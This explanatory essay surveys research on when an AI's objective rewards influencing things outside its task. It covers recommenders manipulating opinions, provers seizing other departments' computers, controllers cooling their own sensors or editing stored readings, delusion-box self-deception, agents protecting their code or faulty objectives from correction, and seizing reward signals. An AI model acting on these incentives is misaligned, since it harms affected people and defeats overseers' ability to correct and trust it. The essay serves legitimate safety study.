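Whether an objective is world-directed depends on which variables have arrows into the utility node. Whether it rewards influence over some outside variable depends on the whole path from the decision to the utility node. An objective can therefore have either property without the other.

An objective can refer to part of the world without creating an incentive to change that part. If a program is scored on how accurately it predicts the times of eclipses, its score depends on the moon's position. But its output doesn't affect the moon, so there is no causal path from the program's output to its score through the moon's position, and no incentive to control that position. (Predictions about people can be different, because people may act on them.) Similarly, the lecturer's objective depends on how many students are ill but gives no reason to influence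 illness, since putting a lecture online doesn't cure anyone.

A closed score ensures that the last arrow starts inside the domain, but it doesn't limit where earlier arrows start. When the robot at the wooden board spills coffee to distract its opponent, only the moves that follow directly affect the result, and those moves are inside the domain. The coffee and the opponent's concentration are outside it, but they lie on the path from the robot's arm to the result, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence both.

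In the tic-tac-toe tournament, such a path ran through the opposing program's memory. In the radio experiment, the causal arrows ran only from the PCs to the circuit. The circuit's arrangement affected how much of the PCs' signal it picked up, so there was an incentive to influence reception but not the PCs.

The claim that only world-directed objectives can create such pressure is therefore false as a general rule. A better condition is that some variable outside the domain lies on a directed path from the decision to the score. Designers can then make a system safer by limiting what the score depends on or what the system can affect. The original thesis may still describe a tendency, since closed scores probably have fewer such paths in typical environments, but this does not follow from the definition of the score.

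### Cutting a path with a path-specific objective

Designers can sometimes remove a dangerous path from the objective without changing the environment. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for *delicate* parts of the environment. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Political beliefs are a natural example, since few people would want a company to specify what its users should believe.

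A path-specific objective counts an action's effects along some paths and ignores those along others. The designers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate variable Z would develop after it. They then score each candidate action as if Z had developed that way, while the action's other effects occur as normal. The recommender's new objective is a special case. The 0.45 in the table is such a score, for polarising posts combined with opinions that nobody has changed.

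Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so pushing appears to gain nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to the person's actual position. A penalty of 11 for pushing would also work here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to write.

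The method's main limitation is that it removes only the reason for influencing the delicate variable, so the influence may continue as a side effect. The same researchers tested three versions of the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they were shown. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues note that stability is hard to prove, though a single example can disprove it.

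The quantities that the method needs are also hard to measure, because nobody can observe a user who has seen polarising posts but has the opinions that neutral posts would have left. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone cannot determine them, except for effects within a single time step. Designers have to simulate the alternative, assume a rule for how the variable would develop, or hold it at its starting value.

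*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how this can bring the manipulation back. In its example, an algorithm for a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. It can match a beginner with an expert who uses an expensive mace that is no better than a sword. The beginner loses, comes to overrate the mace and buys one. The designers try to prevent this by predicting purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. But watching the expert also teaches the beginner how to use a mace, so the skill and the inflated ranking always appear together in the data, and a model could attribute the purchases to either. If it attributes them to the skill, it will predict a sale even with the ranking held fixed, and the algorithm will keep choosing the expert with the mace.

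In the discussion under Armstrong and Gorman's post, the developers of the incentive concept agreed that a system can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive on it. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. The reply was that the problem is worse than ordinary side effects, because a system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. That seems right for the mace, where the prediction model in effect restores the path the designers meant to cut.

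### Influence that no path reveals

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this criticism in work on changing preferences, using a broader definition of an incentive for influence. An objective gives this incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This includes side effects, as long as all optimal policies share them.

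Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences removes the path through later preferences, but such an objective can still fail this broader test. In one of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences will encourage him to write. Derek becomes a poet, his preferences change, and he is miserable by his new standards. The assistant's score rose because he became a poet, and the change in his preferences was a side effect that added nothing to the score.

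The opposite can happen to Bob, who already believes in conspiracy theories when the designers record what he likes. The optimal policy keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back if he loses interest. Using the preferences a person would have had without the system doesn't solve every case either, because Derek might have wanted to be a poet anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. In some examples, a cautious objective doesn't allow the system to take any action.

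*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds side effects of this kind to the diagrams by defining an *impact incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy changes a variable from its value under some baseline policy. A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and the utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no path leads from the variable to the utility. In the example of Bob's fire, there could be an impact incentive on Alice's car without an instrumental one.

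Designers can discourage such effects by subtracting a penalty for moving the variable. But the penalty makes the score depend on the variable, which creates the path that a path-specific objective removes. A recommender penalised for changes in political opinion would have an incentive to control political opinion, if only to keep it where it was. This makes the penalty an awkward remedy for designers who mainly fear manipulation. Carey considers that incentive appropriate in some cases, such as when content creators are radicalising users and the designers want the recommender to counteract them.

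### Limits of the test

A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but a particular system may not have it. If changing users' opinions had no effect on clicks, a recommender would have no incentive to change them, even if its designers had drawn an arrow between the two. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A chess system may have much less incentive to interfere with its opponent's coffee than to capture the opponent's queen.

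An incentive to change users' opinions need not lead a system to change them. Suppose we change the invented numbers so that polarising posts get only 0.48 actual clicks, while neutral posts would get 0.55 from users with polarised opinions. The best policy is then to show neutral posts, which get 0.50 and change nobody's opinion. The incentive still exists by definition, because resetting opinions to their polarised state would raise clicks to 0.55. But the system can polarise users only by showing them polarising posts, which would lower clicks to 0.48.

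Nearly all of these results concern a single decision. Carey uses a combination lock with the code 99 to show how an incentive at one step can depend on decisions at others. The second digit matters only if the system sets the first to 9, since otherwise the lock can't open. The path criterion can still rule out incentives when there are several decisions, if we treat all but one decision as chance nodes, and *MONA* (2025) uses the criterion to compare myopic agents with ordinary ones. Other researchers have extended the diagrams to several agents, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) works out which interventions are possible in such models and uses them to evaluate and modify the agents' incentives.

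The answer can also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Carey considers a program that uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the reward, the future state of the environment lies between the action and the utility, so there is an incentive on that state. If the utility node is the estimate, the future state is a side effect and there is no incentive on it. The physical program is the same in both diagrams, and its actions may be equally well suited to changing the environment. The chess app that keeps customers playing could also be drawn the second way, as a program that picks the move with the largest stored number. The lack of an incentive in that diagram is not reassuring, because the numbers came from the behaviour of real customers.

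The criterion describes optimal policies for the utility in the diagram, but a trained system may have learned to pursue something else. Ward and colleagues check a system's behaviour by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. They apply this check to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin that normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. One agent still went to the end of the level when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so the coin alone had not been its reason for going there. A diagram with the coin as utility would have misrepresented this agent's objective, even though it matched the designers' objective.

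The most serious limit for systems that act outside their domains is that the designers' diagram omits any channel they did not model, sometimes because an arrow is missing. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that predict the same probabilities for every policy, although X affects the utility in only one of them, so observing the system's results under different policies would not show which diagram was correct. They add that causal relationships often follow directly from how people design a system and its objective. This helps with a reward that a program computes in a known way, but much less with a board of transistors.

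In other cases, every arrow is correct but one of them hides the channel. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post observes that a single arrow can always replace a path through a node without changing the diagram's predictions. Layzell could have accurately drawn one arrow from the switch settings to the circuit's output and another from the output to the score. The first arrow would have included the effects of the aerial and the radio signal, but the criterion could not have tested for them because they had no nodes of their own.

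## How a goal confined to one domain can reward taking resources from others

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once suggested that a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build the computers it needed. The machine's goal is confined to mathematics, because nothing else determines whether a proof is valid. But finding a proof takes computation, which takes matter and energy, and nothing in the goal favours leaving matter as it is. The machine can therefore improve its score by taking the planet's resources.

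In a common retelling, the machine turns the whole solar system into "computronium", meaning matter arranged to compute. *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, tentatively traces the story to Minsky. Another entry on the site explains that a mathematical goal makes a direct illustration because it requires only computation.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. The proof needed less computing power than it does in the story. But this doesn't test the story's reasoning, which is about a machine that lacks the resources it needs, can get more of them and has no other goal.

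### A universe made of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of this reasoning in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to answer the common reassurance that a powerful machine with no interest in people would leave them alone.

The model universe has n regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. Events in one region don't directly change the state of another.

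The regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources, which can include energy, matter, machines and technology. At each step the agent assigns resources from the pool to the regions, and the resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The next step's pool consists of the returned and new resources, plus any the agent did not assign. The agent can always halt, which requires no resources.

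The agent's utility is a sum over the regions' final states:

U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent carries out whichever feasible strategy gives the highest U. It is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region. Its actions there can then raise U only by providing resources for use elsewhere. A system with a closed score is indifferent in this sense to everything outside its domain.

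Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a few more terms to describe taking resources. A *null action* produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it uses and at least one action produces something new. It may need resources to start, whereas a *free lunch* needs none. Their example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. Because every action has to return what it uses, the panels strictly qualify only if a time step is long enough for them to return that energy. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it borrows only resources that the strategy does not need in other regions.

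### Why the agent takes what it does not care about

By the model's basic lemma, if a strategy takes only null actions in region i while a compatible cheap lunch is available there, the agent can replace the null actions with the cheap lunch and the new strategy will still be feasible. If the agent is also indifferent to region i, the new strategy has exactly the same utility.

The proof compares the resource pools of the two strategies, which start out the same, at each step. The null actions added nothing to the old pool, and the lunch returns everything it borrows, so the new pool always contains at least everything the old one did. The agent can therefore act in the other regions as before. Those regions end in the same states, and the agent's goal doesn't depend on the state of region i.

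Applying the lemma to an optimal strategy gives the first theorem: if the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a compatible cheap lunch, at least one optimal strategy takes resources there. This shows only that taking them doesn't lower the score, so another optimal strategy might leave the region alone.

The main theorem shows when the agent has a reason to take a region's resources. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. If a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than u, then *every* optimal strategy includes a resource-producing action in region i. A strategy that takes only null actions there gets no new resources from the region, so it can earn at most u elsewhere. Region i itself contributes the same constant whatever happens to it, so the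 cheap lunch combined with the better plan earns more in total.

A final theorem covers an agent that cares about region i to a limited extent. The result still holds if the better plan is worth more than u + Δ, where Δ is the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds all this plausible but "not especially novel". Thorstad gives the example of grinding coffee beans every morning with little care for their welfare, which nobody needs a theorem to predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves write that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But their proof never uses any fact about what the agent values in the other regions, which matters for narrow systems because the agent's goal could be counting correct proofs. The path criterion for causal diagrams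 shows only that an incentive is possible, while this theorem gives conditions under which it exists.

The theorem is also weaker than Minsky's story. It guarantees only one resource-producing action, which could be as small as putting a solar panel on an unused roof. How much the agent takes depends on the case.

### An agent that burns a region for energy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example in which the agent takes nearly everything. In their Bit Universe, each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

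Suppose there are two regions of four bits, and the agent starts with no energy. It gives weight 1 to its own region, which starts as 0000, and weight 0 to region h, which starts as 0110, a pattern someone else may value. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn one of its own bits for every bit it changes, so it can finish with at most two 1s. If it burns all four bits in h, leaving that region as XXXX, it can change all four of its own bits to 1 and score 4.

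In general, if the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h, or all but one. Suppose an optimal strategy left two of them unburned. If a 0 remained in another region, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to change that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside h, because there were at least m zeros to change and h had supplied at most m − 2 units of energy. It could have burned one of the two spare bits instead and, if necessary, burned the other to turn the bit it had saved into a 1. Either way it could have scored more, so the strategy was not optimal.

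Thorstad objects that the designers choose the weights. If people live in region h, the designers could give h a large weight, and resources would flow into it. This is true, but in the Bit Universe it would not help residents who like the pattern 0110. An agent that gives h a positive weight still turns h's bits into 1s or burns them, and leaves at most one 0. To help these residents, the agent's utility function would have to value the pattern they like.

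Giving weight to outside effects in a closed score removes the restriction that was supposed to make the system safe. If a prover earns points only for theorems, the state of the office next door doesn't affect its score, because its designers defined the task that way. They can add a term for the office, but that makes the objective partly world-directed.

### A prover with ten hours

The Bit Universe has no deadline and rewards every additional 1, so extra energy is nearly always useful. Many tasks are not like this. Suppose a program settles 5 conjectures an hour and scores one point for each one it settles within 10 hours. It can also spend an hour taking over some of another department's computers, during which it settles nothing, and then work twice as fast.

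If there are 100 conjectures, the program scores 50 by working steadily. After the detour, it has nine hours at 10 conjectures an hour and scores 90. In the terms of the main theorem, u is 50 and the other department's computers make a plan worth 90 possible, so the optimal strategy takes them. The designers would have to deduct more than 40 points for taking the computers to make the detour a loss.

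If there are only 40 conjectures, the program finishes them all in eight hours without help. The detour would cut that to five hours, but the program gets no credit for finishing early. The table shows two more variations.

| Task | Score without the detour | Score with the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 conjectures | 50 | 90 |
| 60 conjectures | 50 | 60 |
| 40 conjectures | 40 | 40 |
| 100 conjectures, with a referee who must check each proof and can check 5 an hour | 50 | 45 |

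In the last row the program could produce proofs faster, but the referee can't keep up and sits idle for the first hour. (The figures assume that the referee checks each proof as it appears.)

A closed score rewards taking outside resources only under certain conditions. The program must be able to reach the resources, which rules out a search like AlphaZero's that cannot represent anything beyond the board. It must be able to use them for its own task, so computers that can't run its code are useless to it. The extra resources must produce extra points, which the referee prevents. The score must not already be at its maximum. Finally, the program must gain more points from the resources than it loses by spending time getting them, which depends on how long it has left.

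A score is *bounded* if it has a maximum, and *saturated* once it reaches that maximum. The task with 100 conjectures has a bounded score, and so does Minsky's machine, which needs only one proof. But until the machine has that proof, it can still gain from more computers. So we can infer little about a system's need for resources from the size of its task unless we also know how much the system can do with what it has.

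Saturation also affects whether a powerful agent would leave our resources alone because others are plentiful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with solar panels in the asteroid belt would still gain by stripping the Earth, unless doing so took more resources than it yielded. They estimate that an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. Their reply works for an agent that can always use more, but if the asteroid belt is enough to saturate the agent's score, stripping the Earth would not raise it.

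But although saturation removes the reason to take resources, it doesn't provide a reason to leave them. With 40 conjectures both plans score 40, so both are optimal, and the program's choice depends on how it breaks ties. The first theorem describes this situation. Designers who rely on saturation should therefore penalize the detour, and even a tenth of a point would be enough to break the tie.

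*Satisficing*, a rule the economist Herbert Simon proposed, has a similar gap. Under this rule, an agent accepts any plan that is good enough, so a program that accepts any plan worth at least 40 points could accept either of these plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing is safe, because one sure way to reach a threshold is to build a powerful second agent and have it do the work.

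### When success is uncertain

The program with 40 conjectures had nothing to gain from taking the other department's computers because it was certain to finish without them. That changes if there is a 20% chance that the conjectures are unusually hard, which would halve its speed. Without the extra computers, it would settle only 25 hard conjectures in 10 hours, so its expected score would be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 = 37. If it spent the first hour taking them, it would then settle 5 hard conjectures an hour, enough to finish all 40 in the remaining nine hours. With this uncertainty, taking the computers raises its expected score by 3 points, to 40.

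More generally, if a score has a maximum M and the system expects E without outside resources, those resources can raise its expected score by at most M − E. This limits how much risk the system would accept to get them. Suppose someone might catch the system taking the computers and shut it down with a score of zero. With 40 conjectures of uncertain difficulty, a 7.5% chance of this would cancel the advantage of taking them. With 100 conjectures of known difficulty, the chance would have to be about 44%.

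The same limit applies to Minsky's machine once it has found a proof. If it assigns the proof a 99.9% chance of being correct, turning the Earth into computers to check it again would add at most a thousandth of a point to its expected score. Almost any penalty for doing so would outweigh that gain, but without one, a pure maximiser would still do it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a more general version of the point about uncertainty. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Tarsney counts one position as more powerful than another if its set extends beyond the other's in every direction. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's set in this way, because they raise the chance of success at whatever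 the agent attempts.

Any expected utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the more powerful position. The proof starts with the best lottery available in the weaker position. The stronger position also offers every lottery close to that one, so the agent can do better by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

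This result is consistent with the argument from saturation. If a system is already certain of its best outcome, no probability remains to shift towards it, and no set of lotteries can extend further in that direction. Tarsney makes a similar exception for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, which would tempt most expected utility maximisers unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides were very large. Tarsney also acknowledges that real choices usually involve trade-offs, so one position seldom extends beyond another in every direction.

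Tarsney also shows that we can't always say which of two positions an agent would prefer without knowing something about its goals. For example, with ten possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other might let it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. Tarsney calls an agent easy to please if it is content with every outcome but one. It prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 11 in 12. A hard-to-please agent, which wants only one outcome, prefers the second position because its chance there is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. A program that can nearly always finish its 40 conjectures resembles the easy-to-please agent. A backup computer would be more useful to it than a very fast one, and its designers could probably provide a backup.

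### Whether useful resources are worth pursuing

Most philosophical criticism of these arguments concerns superintelligent agents with unknown goals, but some of it also applies to restricted goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many projects, but trying to become a billionaire would take too much time and might fail. An agent that only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire advanced technology or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

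The milk example shows that having a goal is not enough to make outside resources worth pursuing. The program's lost hour is the same kind of drawback. It outweighs the benefit when the referee is slow but not when there are 100 conjectures, so Gallow's distinction is a reason to do the calculation, not a substitute for it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, only the final state counts, so a delay doesn't matter unless some region contains a clock whose reading matters.

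Gallow's second objection is more difficult. An agent that mainly wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to put humanity's atoms to some other use. Gallow argues that real decisions are "grand world" decisions, in which the outcomes include what the agent did, so the agent can care about how it gets its digits as well as how many it gets. Gallow notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares, among others, assume "small world" decisions, in which different acts can lead to exactly the same outcome.

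Gallow then considers an agent whose desires are unknown and treated as a random sample. Given two acts, such an agent would be equally likely to prefer either. In decisions with more options or several stages, Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping present desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

But a closed score that counts only settled conjectures gives 60 conjectures settled on stolen computers the same value as 60 settled honestly. So the assumption Gallow criticises about agents in general is a fair description of this objective. The objection still applies to the objective a system has learned, since a trained prover might have acquired a dislike of detours, or a liking for them, that was not part of its score.

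Thorstad also argues that agents with several goals will not always sacrifice the rest to one, and would not rob a bank even if there were no risk of getting caught. A narrow objective, such as a single closed score, is worse in this respect than a richer set of goals because it contains no concern for other people unless somebody adds it.

Thorstad replies that designers could easily add such a concern. They could have the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². Suppose we apply this to the program with 100 conjectures, but let γ be the probability that people would find the act acceptable. Working steadily has a γ of 1. If the detour has a γ of 0.5, its value falls from 90 to 45, and the program keeps working steadily. If γ is 0.6, the value is 54, and the program takes the computers. Using γ² would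 reduce that value to about 32, so the program would keep working steadily.

This might work well, depending on where the estimate comes from. A fixed model that the program can't alter would give it no reason to change what people think. But if the designers keep the estimate up to date by asking people, the program could have a reason to influence their opinions, like the recommender scored on actual clicks.

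## Scores that are stored or measured by physical machines

When a program earns a point for each conjecture it settles, some machine has to check the proofs, count them and store the total, and training or planning then uses that total. The calculations about conjectures assumed that the stored total was always right. But it can be wrong, and a system can gain by making it wrong, even if the score is defined entirely within the domain.

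Selection favours whatever raises the recorded score, which can differ from the score as defined. If this error is the same for every option, selecting by either score gives the same result, so a counter that starts at five instead of zero does no harm. Problems arise when some options change the error, as the evolved radio did when the equipment recorded a stray signal as an oscillation.

### Cooling the room or cooling the sensor

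Suppose a controller has to cool a hot room to 20 °C. It earns 10 points for reaching the target. It loses 3 points if it cools the whole room, or 1 point if it cools only the temperature sensor, perhaps with a small jet of cold air. The table lists each plan's score under three objectives.

| Plan (invented numbers) | Scored on the sensor's reading | Scored on the room's temperature | Scored in a simulation without the sensor |
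|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the room | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Cool only the sensor | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | not an option |

If the designers score the controller on the sensor's reading, cooling the sensor earns 9 points and cooling the room earns 7, so the controller prefers to cool the sensor. It prefers to cool the room if they score it on the room's actual temperature, because that earns 7 points and cooling the sensor earns −1. In a simulation that represents the room but not the sensor, cooling the sensor isn't an option.

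Scoring the controller on the sensor's reading creates pressure to tamper with the sensor, and scoring it on the room's temperature removes that pressure. The reading is a closed score, a single number inside the control system, and designers might well choose it to keep the controller from interfering with the outside world. The room's temperature is a world-directed objective. In a causal diagram, a path runs from the decision through the sensor's temperature to the reading, but no path runs through the sensor's temperature to the room's temperature. This is the opposite of what we would expect if only world-directed objectives created pressure to act outside the domain.

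This doesn't make the world-directed objective safer overall. A controller scored on the room's temperature may gain by stopping people from opening windows. A controller that cools its own sensor with a jet of air gains nothing from closed windows, but it would lose points if somebody turned off the jet.

Designers also need an instrument to find out the room's temperature, and any instrument provides another reading that could be tampered with. They can at least lower the score for tampering by adding sensors. If there are n sensors, all of them must agree, and cooling each one loses 1 point, then tampering scores 10 − n, and cooling the room scores higher once there are four sensors. On a very hot day, when cooling the room loses 6 points, the designers would need seven. But if the system could fool every sensor at once for a small deduction, for example by editing the stored readings,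 the extra sensors would be useless.

A score can be misleading even when it is recorded correctly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could get a high score without finishing the race. The game does award those points, so the recorded score was correct, but the designers had chosen a score that differed from what they wanted. Cooling the sensor is a different failure because it makes the recorded value differ from the quantity it is supposed to measure.

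### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box* that could alter every input an agent receives, as the jet of air alters the thermometer's reading. The box sits between the agent and its environment and can replace each observation with a different one. The agent controls the box by including a program for it to run in each action. Ring and Orseau model the agent on AIXI, a theoretical planner that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to work out what an ideal planner would do with a given objective.

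Suppose the agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, because a real box can supply a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would always give full reward. The agent will therefore use the box once

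P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

This threshold is two-thirds if honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, and about 91% if it earns 0.9. An agent that does well honestly has less to gain, as with the program that could already settle nearly all its conjectures.

An agent whose goal is to observe a particular result would use the box too. It would show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success, if that was quicker than actually succeeding. A chess-playing agent of this kind could show itself a checkmate. An agent scored on predicting its own observations would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue informally for these claims, without full proofs.

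They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the environment can either leave the reward-seeking agent as it is or replace it with a "simpleton" that always receives zero reward. The original agent can set its own reward to 1 for as long as it exists, so it can lose reward only by being replaced. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only objective is to preserve its own code. The box can fix the reward and still pass on other information, so the agent can continue to watch for threats.

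Omohundro derived self-protection from a utility function that counts future wins in the world. Ring and Orseau derived it from a number in the agent's own input, which matters for narrow systems because almost any score can take that form. But their agent is an ideal planner that knows about the box and counts rewards many steps ahead, so we can't infer from their result how often real systems would behave this way.

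### Scoring a model of the world

A natural remedy is to score an agent on what it believes about the world instead of what it observes. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the states in that model. Hibbard compares this with caring about pet dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Watching a film would change what Hibbard sees without changing Hibbard's beliefs about whether the dogs are happy.

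In the main example, the environment has three true-or-false variables that follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it guesses the third correctly, so its expected utility is the probability that its guess is right. It can also overwrite what it sees. It can work out the hidden variable from unaltered observations made one step earlier, but if it overwrites its observations, it misses the slips and its accuracy gradually falls towards 0.5. Hibbard proves that the agent will leave its observations alone.

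The proof covers only this example. The designers also have to specify something that the agent can match to part of its learned model, or the agent fails. The reason for observing honestly depends on the slips, because in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to look.

Hibbard counts chess among the environments that designers know completely, so they can write the utility function in terms of the model from the start. AlphaZero's search works this way, so a plan to corrupt the file of results could not make any line of play look better. This is a second reason AlphaZero would not tamper with its score. The first is that it has no move that could do so.

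A utility function that scores states of the world can still favour self-delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which the state includes whatever is distorting the agent's input, and the function assigns each state the reward that the agent would observe there. A state in which a delusion fixes the reward at 1 therefore has the highest possible utility. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that utility depends only on the inner state of the world, which does not include the delusion.

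The same problem can arise in the hot room, even with a world-directed objective. An objective that the sensor itself should be at 20 °C is world-directed because the sensor is a physical object, but the controller would still use the jet of air. An objective about the room removes the pressure to do this because cooling the sensor does not cool the room.

### Changing the score's input or its formula

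*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways in which a system can tamper with its reward. The system can change the information that goes into the reward function, which is the program that calculates the reward, or it can change the function itself. In a hypothetical example of the first kind, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Cooling the sensor is also tampering of the first kind. If the controller instead changed its target from 20 °C to the room's present temperature, it would be tampering with the function.

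Both require the system to act in the same environment that calculates the reward, so the simulation without the sensor is safe from this exploit. The simulated score is still in a physical computer's memory, but simulated cooling can't reach that memory unless the simulator has a bug.

To prevent tampering with the reward function, a planner can score future states with the function it has now. An ordinary planner adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. The safer planner, choosing at time k, adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Suppose the room is at 30 °C and the target is 20 °C. The ordinary planner gives a high score to a plan that changes the target to 30 °C. The safer planner gives that plan no value because it still scores the result against 20 °C.

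This remedy can preserve mistakes. Everitt and colleagues show this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent receives a correction if it walks past the user, and it can step on tiles that change which objects are rewarded. An ordinary agent would use the tiles to get rewarded for both rocks and diamonds, then collect everything.

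An agent that applies its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks. It does not tamper to get more reward, but it protects a faulty objective from its designers. A different agent plans as though it would always follow its current reward function. Because it does not account for a correction in its plans, it has no reason to prevent one. It neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

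Even this design assumes that rewards depend on the state of the world and not directly on the future reward function, and that nothing else in the world reacts to that function. If other agents could read the function, for example, a system might change it to persuade them to cooperate. To prevent tampering with the input, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing rewards on the agent's beliefs, much as Hibbard does. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations reveal whether the task is done. They doubt that simply isolating or encrypting the reward process would work against ever more capable agents. Even an agent sealed in a room would be in the same room as the memory that stores its reward.

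### When the agent has to learn what the reward means

These remedies work best when designers can specify what the score should refer to. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that has to learn this from its rewards. Suppose people send the agent a 1 whenever the room is comfortable. It could conclude that its goal is a comfortable room, or that its goal is to receive a 1. The two have always occurred together, and no observation can refute the second hypothesis, so the agent has a reason to take control of the signal.

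The strength of this reason depends on the probability q that the agent assigns to the second hypothesis. With the numbers from the hot room example, cooling the room scores 7 under both hypotheses, and faking the signal has an expected score of 10q − 1, so the agent would fake it only if q were above 0.8. But q would rise if the agent experimented by sending itself a 1 and treated the resulting reward as evidence about its goal.

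Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* explains two of the assumptions that Cohen and colleagues rely on. The agent must have a wide enough range of actions to interfere with its reward, which AlphaZero does not. It must also be likely to beat less capable opponents, including the people who want to stop it, if winning is possible. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the most alarming conclusion, that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. This conclusion goes further than the basic argument about signals, because an agent that is nearly certain of its reward has little to gain from more energy.

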